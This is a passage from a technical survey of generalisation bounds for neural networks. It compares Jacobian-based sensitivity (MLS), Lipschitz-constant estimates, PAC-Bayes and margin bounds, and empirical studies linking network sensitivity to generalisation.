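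The weakness is the product itself, which can exceed the true sensitivity by many orders of magnitude. Wei and Ma point to earlier results showing that proofs of this type cannot avoid it if they restrict only the norms of the weights. They therefore add information about how the network behaves on the training data. Let $\kappa$ be the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian between any two layers on any training input, and $T$ the largest length of any input or vector of hidden activations. For a network with $L$ weight matrices that classifies all the training data correctly with margin at least $\gamma$, and with $\kappa$ and $T$ at least 1, their simplified bound on the test error is

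$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\big(\frac{\kappa}{\gamma}+L^3\kappa^2\big)\,T\,\big(1+\sum_l\|W_l^\top\|_{2,1}^{2/3}\big)^{3/2} + L^2\kappa\,\big(1+\sum_l\|W_l\|_{1,1}^{2/3}\big)^{3/2}}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

plus a small term for the confidence level. The norm $\|W_l\|_{1,1}$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

In the previous section's 20-layer stack, the largest Jacobian norm between any two layers is about 115 on positive inputs, while the product bound is 3.5 billion. But the formula also contains $L^3$, which is 8,000 here.

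The proof is difficult mainly because one cannot choose the family of functions after looking at the data. Wei and Ma get around this by replacing the loss with one that rises to its maximum at any input where a Jacobian or an activation vector exceeds a preset limit. They set the limits to the largest values on the training set, so the training loss does not change. The new loss is never below the original, so a guarantee for it also holds for the original. The new loss has a Lipschitz constant that is a polynomial in the limits rather than a product over all the layers.

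Their theorem requires smooth activation functions, whose slopes cannot change abruptly. As with $V_i$, if the slope could jump, the Jacobian at a training input would not constrain the Jacobian at nearby inputs. For ReLU networks, Wei and Ma sketch a version that also depends on how close the hidden units' inputs are to zero, where the slope jumps. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter had obtained a similar result and found that this dependence made the bound large in practice.

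Wei and Ma's $\kappa$ resembles NMLS in that both involve Jacobians that start at hidden layers, but NMLS includes only those that end at the output, and it averages over the samples.

### PAC-Bayes bounds and weight Jacobians

PAC-Bayes bounds concern networks with random noise in their weights. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, lay out the standard argument:

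1. Before seeing the data, choose a prior, for example a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with the same variance $\nu^2$ for every weight.
2. After training, add Gaussian noise of variance $\nu^2$ to the trained weights $\theta$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far this distribution is from the prior, is $\|\theta\|^2/2\nu^2$.
3. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every score by less than $\gamma/4$ at every input. Then the noise cannot turn a prediction with margin $\gamma$ into an error, and the test error of the network without noise is at most

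$$\hat L_\gamma + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(6n/\tau)}{n-1}} .$$

More noise means a smaller KL term, so a network whose output reacts little to weight changes gets a better bound. In 2017 Neyshabur and colleagues worked out how much noise a ReLU network with $L$ layers of width $h$ can tolerate. They showed that noise matrices $U_l$, if they are small enough, change the output by at most

$$e\,R\,\prod_l\|W_l\|_2\,\sum_l\frac{\|U_l\|_2}{\|W_l\|_2} .$$

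In the resulting bound, the main term under the square root is

$$\frac{R^2L^2h\ln(Lh)}{\gamma^2 n}\,\prod_l\|W_l\|_2^2\,\sum_l\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_2^2} .$$

The product bound appears again, here as the factor by which noise in one layer can grow in the others.

The noise in this argument is equally strong in all directions, which is wasteful if the output reacts strongly to only a few of them. Yi and colleagues look for a matrix $A$ such that a weight change $u$ alters every score by at most $\|Au\|_2$. They then choose the noise that nearly minimises the KL term. Its covariance is $\nu^2$ times

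$$\Big(I + \frac{16c_0\|\theta\|^2}{\gamma^2}A^\top A\Big)^{-1}, \qquad c_0 \approx 4.05 ,$$

which puts less noise where the output is sensitive.

The gain depends on what one can prove about $A$. If $A$ is diagonal, the factor $h\ln(Lh)$ in the earlier bound becomes $h^2$, which is 60 times larger for ten layers of width 512, ignoring constants. If $A$ has low rank, the factor becomes the number of classes $k$. For the same network with ten classes, the factor is about 440 times smaller than the original and the bound about 21 times smaller.

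The argument for a low-rank $A$ is that a network with $k$ outputs has a weight Jacobian of rank at most $k$ at any one input. But the same $A$ has to work for all inputs, and the $k$ sensitive directions can differ between them. Yi and colleagues accept that a network without the assumed structure has to use the diagonal version. Both versions still contain the product of spectral norms.

Two further papers apply the approach to graph neural networks, which process data made up of nodes and connections. *Topology-Aware PAC-Bayesian Generalization Analysis for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) derives the weight Jacobian of each layer and bounds the slopes of the activations by 1, which again leaves a product of weight matrices. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) covers test inputs that an adversary has altered by up to a distance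 $\epsilon$. In effect, its bound contains $R+\epsilon$ in place of $R$.

A PAC-Bayes bound for linear models requires the model to be fixed before seeing the training data, so it does not cover the linear approximation of a trained network at its final weights. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes this flaw in an argument that would avoid the product by using the trained network's measured weight Jacobian. The bound would be tight if the rank of that Jacobian on the training set were much smaller than the number of samples. Newer PAC-Bayes theorems allow priors that depend on the data, and might repair the argument.

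None of these results derives a generalisation guarantee from low MLS. They require low sensitivity to the weights, and the first-layer inequality shows only that low weight sensitivity implies low input sensitivity, not the converse. In the running example, the two training inputs have equal input sensitivity but very different weight gradients.

### A bound through geometric complexity

Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2023), in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*, propose a bound without weight norms or any reference to the architecture. They assume that the input distribution satisfies a Poincaré inequality with constant $\rho$, meaning that the variance of any function is at most $\rho$ times its mean squared gradient. This rules out data in separate clusters, since a function can be constant on each cluster and still vary between them. For two classes,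 their theorem states that with probability at least $1-\tau$ every network has a test error of at most

$$\hat L_\gamma + \frac{12\sqrt\pi}{\gamma n}\left(a_2 + \sqrt{\frac{a_1\rho}{\tau}}\right) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2n}} ,$$

where $a_1$ is a limit on the geometric complexity, averaged over the whole input distribution, and $a_2$ a limit on the size of the mean output.

The theorem cannot be correct as stated, because the coin-toss function violates it. The uniform distribution on a cube satisfies a Poincaré inequality. The function's geometric complexity over the whole cube is about $5\times10^{-11}$, because its steep slopes occupy so little volume. Its mean output is practically zero and all its training margins are 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.05$, the formula limits the test error to about 1.8%, but no function can predict coin tosses with an error below 50%. (The theorem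 asks for a differentiable function, and one can round off the corners without noticeably changing these numbers.)

Munn and colleagues make a mistake in the covering step. They show that a single function's value at a random input probably lies in a certain interval, and then count how many small intervals cover it. But the capacity of a family of functions depends on how many combinations of values its members can take on all $n$ inputs together, and the coin-toss construction can produce every combination of labels.

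A function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can have a geometric complexity of zero if all the data lie where it is flat. Munn and colleagues regard this as an advantage, but it is a drawback for a generalisation guarantee, because steep regions left out of the average can still separate the training labels. Their experiments, which compare geometric complexity with the difference between training and test accuracy during training, do not depend on the theorem.

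The same paper also claims that, for a function with Lipschitz constant $C$, the geometric complexity averaged over the whole distribution exceeds its sample average by at most $C\sqrt{\ln(2/\tau)/2n}$. This cannot be right either, because doubling the function quadruples the geometric complexity but only doubles $C$. A standard concentration inequality gives the factor $\min(k,d)\,C^2$ in place of $C$. Even then, the result holds only for a function chosen independently of the sample, so estimating a trained network's average sensitivity on new inputs this way requires inputs that were not in its training set.

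### Why an average is weaker than a maximum

The table lists the sensitivity quantity in each theorem and the feature that keeps the coin-toss function from being a counterexample.

| Theorem | Sensitivity quantity | What rules out the coin-toss function |
|---|---|---|
| MacDonald and colleagues | maximum Jacobian norm over the samples | variation of the Jacobian near each sample |
| Ma and Ying | maximum input gradient, bounded through SGD's stability | limited growth of the weight gradient |
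| Sokolić and colleagues | maximum Jacobian norm around each sample | tiny flip radius |
| Bartlett and colleagues | product of spectral norms | product of at least 200 |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | product of spectral norms | product of at least 200 |
| Wei and Ma | maximum Jacobian norm between layers | smooth activations and weight norms |
| Munn and colleagues | average squared Frobenius norm | nothing |

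None of the valid theorems contains MLS. MLS is an average over samples, and the maximum over $n$ samples can be up to $n$ times the average. If one training input out of 50,000 has a Jacobian norm of 50,000 and the others have zero, the MLS is 1. A proof that uses only the average must therefore allow for a norm of $n$ times the average at any given sample.

Ma and Ying's stability condition bounds the average of the $2s$-th powers of the gradients. Converting this to a bound on the maximum introduces a factor of $n^{1/(2s)}$, which shrinks as $s$ grows. For 50,000 samples, the factor is 224 at $s=1$, which corresponds to sharpness, but only 1.7 at $s=10$.

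In the covering argument the maximum is avoidable. Let $p_i$ be the share of new inputs whose nearest training input is $x_i$. The proof then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-g(x)\| \;\le\; \delta\Big(C_g + \sum_i p_i\big(\|J(x_i)\|_2+V_i\big)\Big).$$

If all the shares were equal, the Jacobian norms in the sum would add up to the MLS. In general they add up to at most $n\max_i p_i$ times the MLS. This factor is much less than $n$ if no training input is nearest to an unusually large share of new inputs. The average of the $V_i$ remains, and MLS gives no information about it.

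Margin theorems can also tolerate some exceptions. The MLS is the average Jacobian norm over the training inputs, so at most 5% of them can have a norm above 20 times the MLS. In Wei and Ma's approach, one could set the limit for the input-output Jacobian at 20 times the MLS and count the inputs above it as errors, which would add at most 5 percentage points to the training error. A low MLS could therefore contribute to such a guarantee, but only with similar limits on the Jacobians between the layers.

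### Why fitting the data requires some sensitivity

The steepness that training forces on a network has a simple lower limit. If $f$ comes within $\ell$ of the targets at two training inputs, its Lipschitz constant satisfies

$$C \;\ge\; \frac{\|g(x_i)-g(x_j)\| - 2\ell}{\|x_i-x_j\|} .$$

As training reduces $\ell$, this lower limit rises. Moving the targets closer together lowers the limit. For example, 10% label smoothing reduces the distance between the targets of two classes from 1.41 to 1.27.

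MacDonald and colleagues also state a lower bound on the Jacobian norm at the training inputs themselves. Under the covering assumption, the sample-maximum Jacobian norm is at least the largest value of the fraction above, over all pairs of training inputs, minus the largest $V_i$. They use this theorem to explain progressive sharpening.

The theorem needs one more condition than the paper lists. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with target 0 for inputs between 0 and 0.1 and target 1 for inputs between 0.9 and 1. Let $f$ be 0 up to 0.3, rise to 1 at 0.7 and stay at 1 after that. With enough samples, $\delta$ is below 0.2, and the Jacobian is zero within $\delta$ of every training input. All the $V_i$ are then zero. The theorem would therefore imply a sensitivity of at least 1 at some training input, but the sensitivity is 0 at all of them.

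The argument works if the straight line between any two training inputs stays within the region the training data cover, as it does when the inputs fill a cube. If there is a gap between classes, the Lipschitz constant has to grow, but the Jacobian at the training inputs can stay small.

**Noisy labels.** In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a stronger limit in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Suppose the labels contain noise that no function of the input can predict, and a network with $P$ parameters of limited size fits the $n$ training labels more closely than the noise level. Then, for inputs with a typical length of 1 in $d$ dimensions, its Lipschitz constant is with high probability at least of the order of

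$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}} ,$$

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for how far the training error lies below the noise level.

The main assumption is isoperimetry. As Munn and colleagues restate it, a function with Lipschitz constant $C$ differs from its mean by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-dt^2/(2cC^2)}$, where $c$ is a constant. When the dimension $d$ is high, a function with a small Lipschitz constant is therefore almost constant over most of the data. Munn and colleagues relate the assumption to a stronger variant of the Poincaré inequality.

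The proof idea takes three steps:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant $C$. To fit noise, it has to deviate from its mean in the right direction at many independent inputs. The probability of this is about $e^{-nd/C^2}$, leaving out constants.
2. A family with $P$ parameters contains roughly $e^P$ functions that differ noticeably from one another, again up to logarithms in the exponent.
3. For any of them to have a realistic chance of fitting the noise, $P$ has to be at least about $nd/C^2$. Solving for $C$ gives the law.

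About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ labels, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about $nd$ parameters, where $d$ is the input dimension. If CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images filled all 3,072 input dimensions, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant would be about 3.9 for a network with 10 million parameters and would fall to 1 at about 154 million. Real images vary in far fewer directions, which lowers the bound.

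The law implies a kind of generalisation guarantee, since a network whose Lipschitz constant is well below $\sqrt{nd/P}$ cannot have memorised the noise in its training labels. A low MLS gives no such guarantee, because the coin-toss function memorises 50,000 random labels with an MLS of zero and a Lipschitz constant of 200.

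## Measurements of how loose the bounds are

Most generalisation theorems for deep networks contain a product bound or another stand-in for the Lipschitz constant, so their usefulness depends on how closely these quantities match the sensitivity of real networks. Computing the Lipschitz constant of a large network exactly is infeasible, so researchers compute a lower and an upper bound on it and compare the two.

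### Bounding the Lipschitz constant from both sides

Khromov and Singh used the simplest lower bound, the sample-maximum Jacobian norm, and the simplest upper bound, the product bound. What they call the effective Lipschitz constant, the largest Jacobian norm in and around the region the data come from, lies between these two bounds.

Their clearest test is a toy problem with two inputs and three slightly overlapping classes. They trained a fully connected ReLU network until it classified every training point correctly. The sample maximum was 135.8 and the product bound was 389.1. With only two inputs, they could also evaluate the Jacobian at a million points spread over the input square, and the largest norm they found was 144.2. The sample maximum was 6% below this estimate, and the product bound was 2.7 times the estimate.

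Khromov and Singh trained networks with cross-entropy loss on MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals modelled on handwritten digits. At a width of 256 units, the lower bound grew 63-fold during training and the upper bound 66-fold. At a width of 65,536, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower therefore hardly changed in the narrow network and fell to a quarter of its initial value in the wide one. Since the upper bound cannot be smaller than the lower one, the ratio in the wide network must have been at least 4 before training. Khromov and Singh describe the two bounds as drifting apart, which is true of the difference between them.

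They also evaluated the Jacobian on a larger set that included the test data and random weighted averages of training and test samples. The maximum over this set was much closer to the lower bound than to the upper bound.

The gap is far larger in deep networks. For ResNet50 on 200,000 ImageNet images, the product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the sample maximum. It was already of the order of $10^{27}$ before training. Spread evenly over the network's 50 weight layers, 40 orders of magnitude correspond to a factor of about 6 per layer. This is roughly twice the factor of $\pi$ per activation layer that Scaman and Virmaux derived for randomly aligned layers. (A vision transformer has no finite product bound to compare with, so Khromov and Singh report only lower bounds for it.)

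Some of the looseness comes from width and is present before training. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) studies ReLU networks with one output and random Gaussian weights of roughly the size used to start training. It proves that with one hidden layer and $d$ inputs, the Lipschitz constant is within a constant factor of $\sqrt d$ however many hidden units there are. The product bound for the same network is about $\sqrt2\,(\sqrt N + \sqrt d)$ by standard results on random matrices, so it grows with the number of hidden units $N$. For 100 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, the product bound is about 156, compared with $\sqrt d = 10$.

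The theory is less precise for deeper networks. For $L$ hidden layers, Geuchen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average Lipschitz constant that is still proportional to $\sqrt d$, but their upper bound contains the factor $(2\sqrt2)^L$, which is 32,768 for ten hidden layers.

### What a finite sample can miss

The toy problem suits sampling for two reasons. First, its dimension is low. A million grid points give 1,000 points per axis in two dimensions, but only about four per axis in ten dimensions. Second, its classes overlap, so some training points lie close to the boundary between classes, where the function is steepest. If the classes were far apart, the network could be steep in the gap and flat at every training point. Khromov and Singh argue that real data resemble the toy problem in this respect, because adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies)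 show that the boundary is close to the training data.

To test whether the sample maximum is still representative on ImageNet, they formed weighted averages of the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms. For ResNet18, they compared the norms at a million such averages with those on the entire training set. The distribution at the averages was shifted to higher values, but by less than a factor of two.

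This makes it unlikely that the sample maximum is wrong by anything like 40 orders of magnitude within the region tested. But that region is small, because weighted averages of 1,000 images span at most 999 dimensions and the input has 150,528. A function like the coin-toss example, which is flat at every training point and steep in thin shells around them, would probably pass this test too, since random averages would almost never land in a shell.

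Khromov and Singh also tried adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images, and inputs outside the training distribution for MNIST1D. Both raised the lower bound only marginally. However, adversarial attacks are normally designed to find inputs with a high loss, which are not necessarily where the Jacobian is largest.

A more direct search would use gradient ascent on the Jacobian norm. Luo and colleagues use this kind of search to check the Lipschitz constants of activation functions, for which exact values are available. They found that earlier papers had used 1 for both softmax and the sigmoid, whereas the correct values are 1/2 and 1/4. Such errors multiply across layers in a product bound, so using 1 instead of 1/4 in a network with ten sigmoid layers makes the bound about a million times too large.

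None of this affects MLS, which is defined only on the training samples. Averaging over a random subset of them gives an unbiased estimate of the full average, whereas leaving out samples can only lower the sample maximum. The gap between the product bound and MLS can therefore be measured, and it is at least as large as the gap between the bound and the sample maximum.

### Where the sharpness bound loses most

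The bound that links MLS to sharpness consists of three inequalities, running from $A$ (the MLS) through $B$ and $C$ to $D$. $C$ contains the gradient for the first layer's weights, and $D$ contains the gradient for all the weights, which is what sharpness measures. Chen and colleagues computed all four quantities for a fully connected network trained on FashionMNIST. The inequalities held, and the gap between $C$ and $D$ was large compared with the other two gaps.

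The size of this gap depends on a single ratio. Everything in $C$ and $D$ is the same except for the gradient terms, so

$$\frac{D}{C} = \sqrt{\frac{S}{S_1}},$$

where $S$ is the sharpness and $S_1$ the part of it that comes from the first layer. If four layers contributed equally, $D$ would be twice $C$. A tenfold gap would mean that the first layer contributes only 1% of the sharpness.

Chen and colleagues then trained 100 four-layer networks on FashionMNIST with different learning rates, batch sizes and random starting weights. Across these networks, $C$ correlated positively with MLS and $D$ correlated negatively with it, which they attribute to the factor in front of $\sqrt S$.

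That cannot be the whole explanation, because $C$ contains the same factor. Suppose one network has larger first-layer weights than another and correspondingly smaller weights in later layers. Its gradient for the first-layer weights is then smaller, which cancels the larger factor in $C$. The gradients for the other layers do not shrink in the same way, so they do not cancel the factor in $D$.

Halving $W$ and multiplying $V$ by 2.2 reproduces this reversal in the running example and makes all outputs 10% larger than in the original network.

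| | Original | $W$ halved, $V$ times 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| MLS ($A$) | 1.5 | 1.65 |
| $C$ | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| $D$ | 11.2 | 7.5 |

$C$ rises by 10%, as the MLS does, but $D$ falls by a third. $D$ is closer to the MLS in the second network, so it becomes tighter but ranks the two networks in the wrong order.

The bound on NMLS, which includes the weights of every layer, did not have this problem in any of Chen and colleagues' experiments.

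### How close certified bounds come

The largest sensitivity found in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum, so a guarantee for untested inputs requires a tighter upper bound. On a 30-layer network, Xu and Sivaranjani's certified bound came close to the Jacobian norm only within a very small ball around one input.

A broader comparison tested 13 methods on random ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 units, with a time limit of ten minutes. Each network had five inputs and two outputs, and the local methods covered a ball of radius 1. Methods with a separate multiplier for each unit gave the tightest bounds. These were LipSDP, a variant called GLipSDP and the most accurate version of the paper's own local method. The method of Combettes and Pesquet gave looser bounds than all the others except LipDiff. It also stopped working at 20 layers, and SeqLip produced no result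 even at five layers of 40 units.

They then tested networks with 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 units, the largest with about a million weights. Full LipSDP could not finish within an hour, so they split each network into pieces of ten layers, solved each piece separately and multiplied the resulting bounds. This brings back the looseness of the product bound wherever two pieces meet. In the running example, splitting the network between $W$ and $V$ would raise LipSDP's bound from the exact value of 1.5 to 9. With one multiplier per layer, the split version of LipSDP gave looser bounds than ECLipsE-Fast, which treats the whole network together without solving an optimisation problem.

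Syed and Hu measured how much their formulas improve on ECLipsE-Fast in random networks with 100 units per layer. The best-performing variant, ECLipsE-GC, sets each unit's multiplier from sums of matrix entries.

| Layers | ECLipsE-Fast | ECLipsE-GC | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 3% |
| 30 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 4% |
| 50 | 39.53 | 37.43 | 5% |
| 75 | 5.63 | 5.21 | 7% |
| 100 | 74.57 | 67.64 | 9% |

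The gain over ECLipsE-Fast increases with depth but stays small. ECLipsE-Fast overestimated the Lipschitz constant of the 20-layer stack of two-layer blocks by a factor of about 100,000, so reducing that estimate by a few per cent would make no practical difference. Syed and Hu compare their formulas only with ECLipsE-Fast, so their figures do not show how far either method is from the true constant. Raising a free constant in one of their bounds from 1 to 1.3 tightened the bound on small MNIST networks but loosened it on the deep random ones.

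Measuring distances differently can also tighten the bounds. Pintore and Després measure changes by the sum of the absolute values of the entries, or by the largest absolute value, whereas MLS uses ordinary length. In either norm, they can bound the sensitivity by replacing every weight with its absolute value, multiplying the matrices together and taking the norm of the result. In the running example this gives 1.5, the exact sensitivity in these norms, because the bound accounts for how the layers combine. They also derive a sharper bound, which was exact on a test network with a known Lipschitz constant.

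These bounds apply to MLS indirectly, because a matrix's spectral norm is at most the square root of the product of its norms under the other two measures. Their weakness is that taking absolute values removes any cancellation between positive and negative weights, and trained networks have many of both.

### Generalisation bounds on trained networks

A bound on an error rate is vacuous if it is above 1, because no error rate can exceed 1. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based generalisation bounds as generally vacuous. It adds that some are negatively correlated with generalisation, and that others cannot be computed because they require a bounded input space or contain unknown universal constants. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) also calls most existing norm-based bounds vacuous. It notes that PAC-Bayes methods have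 given non-vacuous bounds for some networks, but that these bounds apply to a network with random weights and not to the trained network.

The bound of Bartlett and colleagues is proportional to the product of spectral norms and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of training samples $n$. Compensating for ResNet50's gap of 40 orders of magnitude would therefore take $10^{80}$ times as many images.

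Replacing the product with the exact sensitivity would not always make the generalisation bound useful. Suppose a network has three weight matrices, each equal to the $100\times100$ identity. The product bound is 1, which is exact if some input keeps all the units active, but the sum over layers in the bound of Bartlett and colleagues equals $3^{3/2}\times100 \approx 520$. With 60,000 samples and a margin equal to the largest input norm, their bound is about 2.1 even without its constants and logarithms. All the slack here comes from the measure of how many different functions the weights could represent.

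In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter trained fully connected networks on MNIST subsets of increasing size, keeping fixed the margin that the networks had to reach. The test error fell as the training set grew, but norm-based bounds, including that of Bartlett and colleagues, rose. This is a more serious problem than looseness, because a bound that is a million times too large could still fall with the error as the training set grows.

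The bound can increase with the training set size $n$ even if the weights grow slowly. In a network with five weight matrices, the product of the spectral norms outgrows the $\sqrt n$ in the bound's denominator if each norm rises by more than about 7% every time the training set doubles. In deeper networks, even less growth per layer is enough.

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, report a norm-based bound that stays below 1 for very wide networks. They study networks with one hidden layer on two easy binary classification tasks, telling the digits 1 and 7 apart with 13,007 MNIST images and telling aeroplanes from cars with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The networks had 64 to 262,144 hidden units for MNIST and 64 to 131,072 for CIFAR-10.

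Their bound relies on the fact that training usually moves the weights of the hidden layer only a short distance from their random starting values. For hidden unit $j$, let $w_j$ be the vector of incoming weights, $w_j^{(0)}$ its starting value and $v_{kj}$ the weight from the unit to output $k$. The main quantity is

$$\kappa = \sum_j\sum_k |v_{kj}|\,\|w_j - w_j^{(0)}\| .$$

A unit contributes to $\kappa$ only if it has moved and the output uses it. Earlier bounds multiplied the total distance moved by the total size of the output weights. Lei and Xie give the example of a network with a single output and equal output weights in which only one of $m$ hidden units has moved, which makes their measure smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$, or 512 for their widest network.

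One earlier bound for ReLU networks also contains a separate term that, for inputs of length 1, is $\sqrt{m/n}$ up to constants and logarithms. In the digits task, this term alone exceeds 1 when there are more hidden units than images, and it reaches 4.5 at the largest width.

A bound below 1 on the test error may still be too weak to show that the network has learned anything. With two equally common classes, random guessing is wrong half the time, so the bound has to be below 0.5. Lei and Xie varied the width of the network with the number of samples fixed, which does not test whether their bound avoids the problem that Nagarajan and Kolter found. Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to a logarithmic factor. Both bounds concern Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a whole family of networks can fit random labels, so the match does not show that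 the upper bound is close to the error of the one trained network.

This bound is also less closely related to sensitivity than earlier ones. If the starting weights are zero and the activation is ReLU, $\kappa$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. In the running example it is then 3, compared with a true sensitivity of 1.5 and a product of Frobenius norms of 9.25. With random starting weights, however, a network whose weights have not changed has $\kappa = 0$ whatever its sensitivity. The non-vacuous result therefore supports the idea that staying close to the starting weights matters, but it is not evidence that low MLS helps.

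### Slack that changes the ranking

The absolute size of a bound matters when it is used as a guarantee, but an extremely loose bound can still be used to compare networks if it is loose by a similar factor for each of them. If two networks have sensitivities 1 and 2, bounds of 1,000 and 2,000 rank them correctly, while the tighter bounds of 3 and 2.5 do not.

The product bound sometimes changes much as the sample maximum does. In the MNIST1D network with 256 units, both grew by nearly the same factor during training. Khromov and Singh also trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, and the average Jacobian norm, the sample maximum and the product bound all peaked at about the same width. In the wide MNIST1D network, however, the product bound grew only a quarter as much as the sample maximum.

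Chen and colleagues give an even looser bound for the local volumetric ratio, the factor by which a network changes the volume of a small region around an input. This ratio equals the product of the Jacobian's singular values, and the bound is tight only if they are all equal. If a network has ten outputs and its Jacobian has one singular value of 10 and nine of 1, the ratio is 10, but the first step in deriving the bound already gives about 154,000. Even so, the logarithm of the volumetric ratio correlated well with sharpness across their trained networks.

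Tight bounds can rank the same networks in different orders. Syed and Hu's results for four three-layer MNIST networks include a case where the network that appears most sensitive depends on the method. Of their variants, ECLipsE-Shift gives the lowest values here.

| Units per layer | ECLipsE-Fast | ECLipsE-GC | ECLipsE-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.79 | 18.23 | 17.32 |
| 200 | 19.66 | 20.58 | 19.04 |
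| 300 | 19.50 | 20.82 | 18.44 |
| 400 | 19.92 | 21.38 | 18.92 |

ECLipsE-Fast and ECLipsE-GC give the largest bound for the network with 400 units, while ECLipsE-Shift gives the largest for the one with 200. All the values are valid upper bounds, and the three methods differ by at most about 13% for any of the networks. At least one of these rankings must differ from the ranking by true Lipschitz constant. The bounds for the three wider networks differ by only a few per cent, which is less than the differences between methods, so they cannot be used to rank these networks by their true Lipschitz constants.

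In a comparison of only two MNIST networks, one trained in the usual way and one trained to resist small input changes, Xu and Sivaranjani's local bounds agreed with the networks' actual robustness. Training had deliberately made these networks different, and larger differences are easier to detect. Networks that differ only in learning rate or random starting weights are a harder test, and $D$ ranked MLS the wrong way round in such a group.

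## Whether less sensitive networks generalise better: comparisons across trained models

The simplest way to test whether less sensitive networks generalise better is to train many networks and compare their sensitivity with their generalisation. Researchers who have done this usually found that less sensitive networks do generalise better, but the strength of the relation depends heavily on how they measured sensitivity, whether they judged the networks by accuracy or by loss, and what else differed between the networks.

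| Study | Networks | Training loss | Generalisation measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak and colleagues | fully connected | cross-entropy | gap in accuracy |
| Forouzesh and colleagues | fully connected and convolutional | mostly cross-entropy | test loss |
| Khromov and Singh | mainly convolutional, many widths | mostly cross-entropy | test loss |
| MacDonald and colleagues | ResNet18 and VGG11 | cross-entropy | gap in loss |
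| Chen and colleagues | VGG-11, LeNet, fully connected | squared error | generalisation gap |

Only two of these groups measured MLS itself: Chen and colleagues, and Khromov and Singh, who call it the average Jacobian norm.

### Thousands of fully connected networks

Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks with randomly chosen settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar image dataset with 100 classes. Widths ranged from 1 to 65,536 units and depths from 2 to 65 layers. The activation function, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and scale of the initial weights also varied. To separate generalisation from the ability to fit the data, they compared only networks that fit the training set perfectly or almost perfectly (2,160 on CIFAR-10 and 2,097 on CIFAR-100). A smaller experiment covered 144 combinations of width, depth and activation on each of four image datasets,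 with eight random starts per combination.

On all four datasets, the average Jacobian norm correlated with the gap between training and test accuracy. The training loss was a poor predictor of this gap by comparison. The number of times hidden units switch on or off as an image slides sideways was also a poor predictor, because it depends strongly on how many units the network has. Limited computing time biased the comparison towards small networks, and the few networks with 65,536 units per layer all had a depth of 2.

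With ten classes, the Frobenius norm is at most $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times the spectral norm, so their choice of norm hardly matters. Their use of softmax probabilities and test images matters more.

They also trained pairs of networks that shared every setting except one. Four changes reduced both the accuracy gap and the Jacobian norm: using the true labels instead of random ones, adding shifted and flipped copies of the images, using ReLU instead of an activation that flattens out on both sides, and training on small batches instead of the whole dataset at once. These pairs are better evidence than a scatter plot of unrelated networks, but they do not show that the lower sensitivity caused the improvement. Training on shifted images, for example, teaches a network to classify a shifted ship as a ship, and the lower sensitivity could be a side effect.

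In another experiment, Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and moved the input along ellipses. Some ellipses passed through three training digits and others ran through random parts of the input space. The Jacobian norm dropped sharply near the training digits and stayed about the same along the random ellipses. Between the digits, it was higher when they belonged to different classes. MLS therefore averages over the points where a trained network tends to be least sensitive.

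### Sensitivity at single test images

Novak and colleagues also asked whether the Jacobian norm at one test image predicts the loss on that image. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct class, $k$ the number of classes and $M$ the mean squared length of a score's input gradient. If all the score gradients have similar lengths, then approximately

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{k}{k-1}}\;\sqrt M\,p(1-p)\;\le\;\left\|\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}\right\|\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\sqrt M\,p(1-p) .$$

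The derivation also requires the gradients of different scores to be roughly perpendicular. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the network is undecided but 0.0099 at both $p = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$, so a confidently wrong prediction is as insensitive as a confidently correct one. Consistent with this, some misclassified images had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones, but the images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified.

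The formula suggests a confound in the comparison across networks. The Jacobian norm of the probabilities depends on both the steepness of the scores, $\sqrt M$, and the network's confidence. Two networks with equally steep scores can differ in this norm just because one has low confidence on more test images. Networks often misclassify low-confidence images, so part of the correlation between the norm and the accuracy gap may reflect the link between low confidence and error rather than smoothness.

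The softmax is probably not the whole explanation, because the pattern also appears without one. Novak and colleagues found a similar but noisier relation in networks trained with squared error. Chen and colleagues trained a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10 with squared error and found that sharpness and MLS were both higher on misclassified test images than on the test set as a whole.

### Test loss and the scale of the scores

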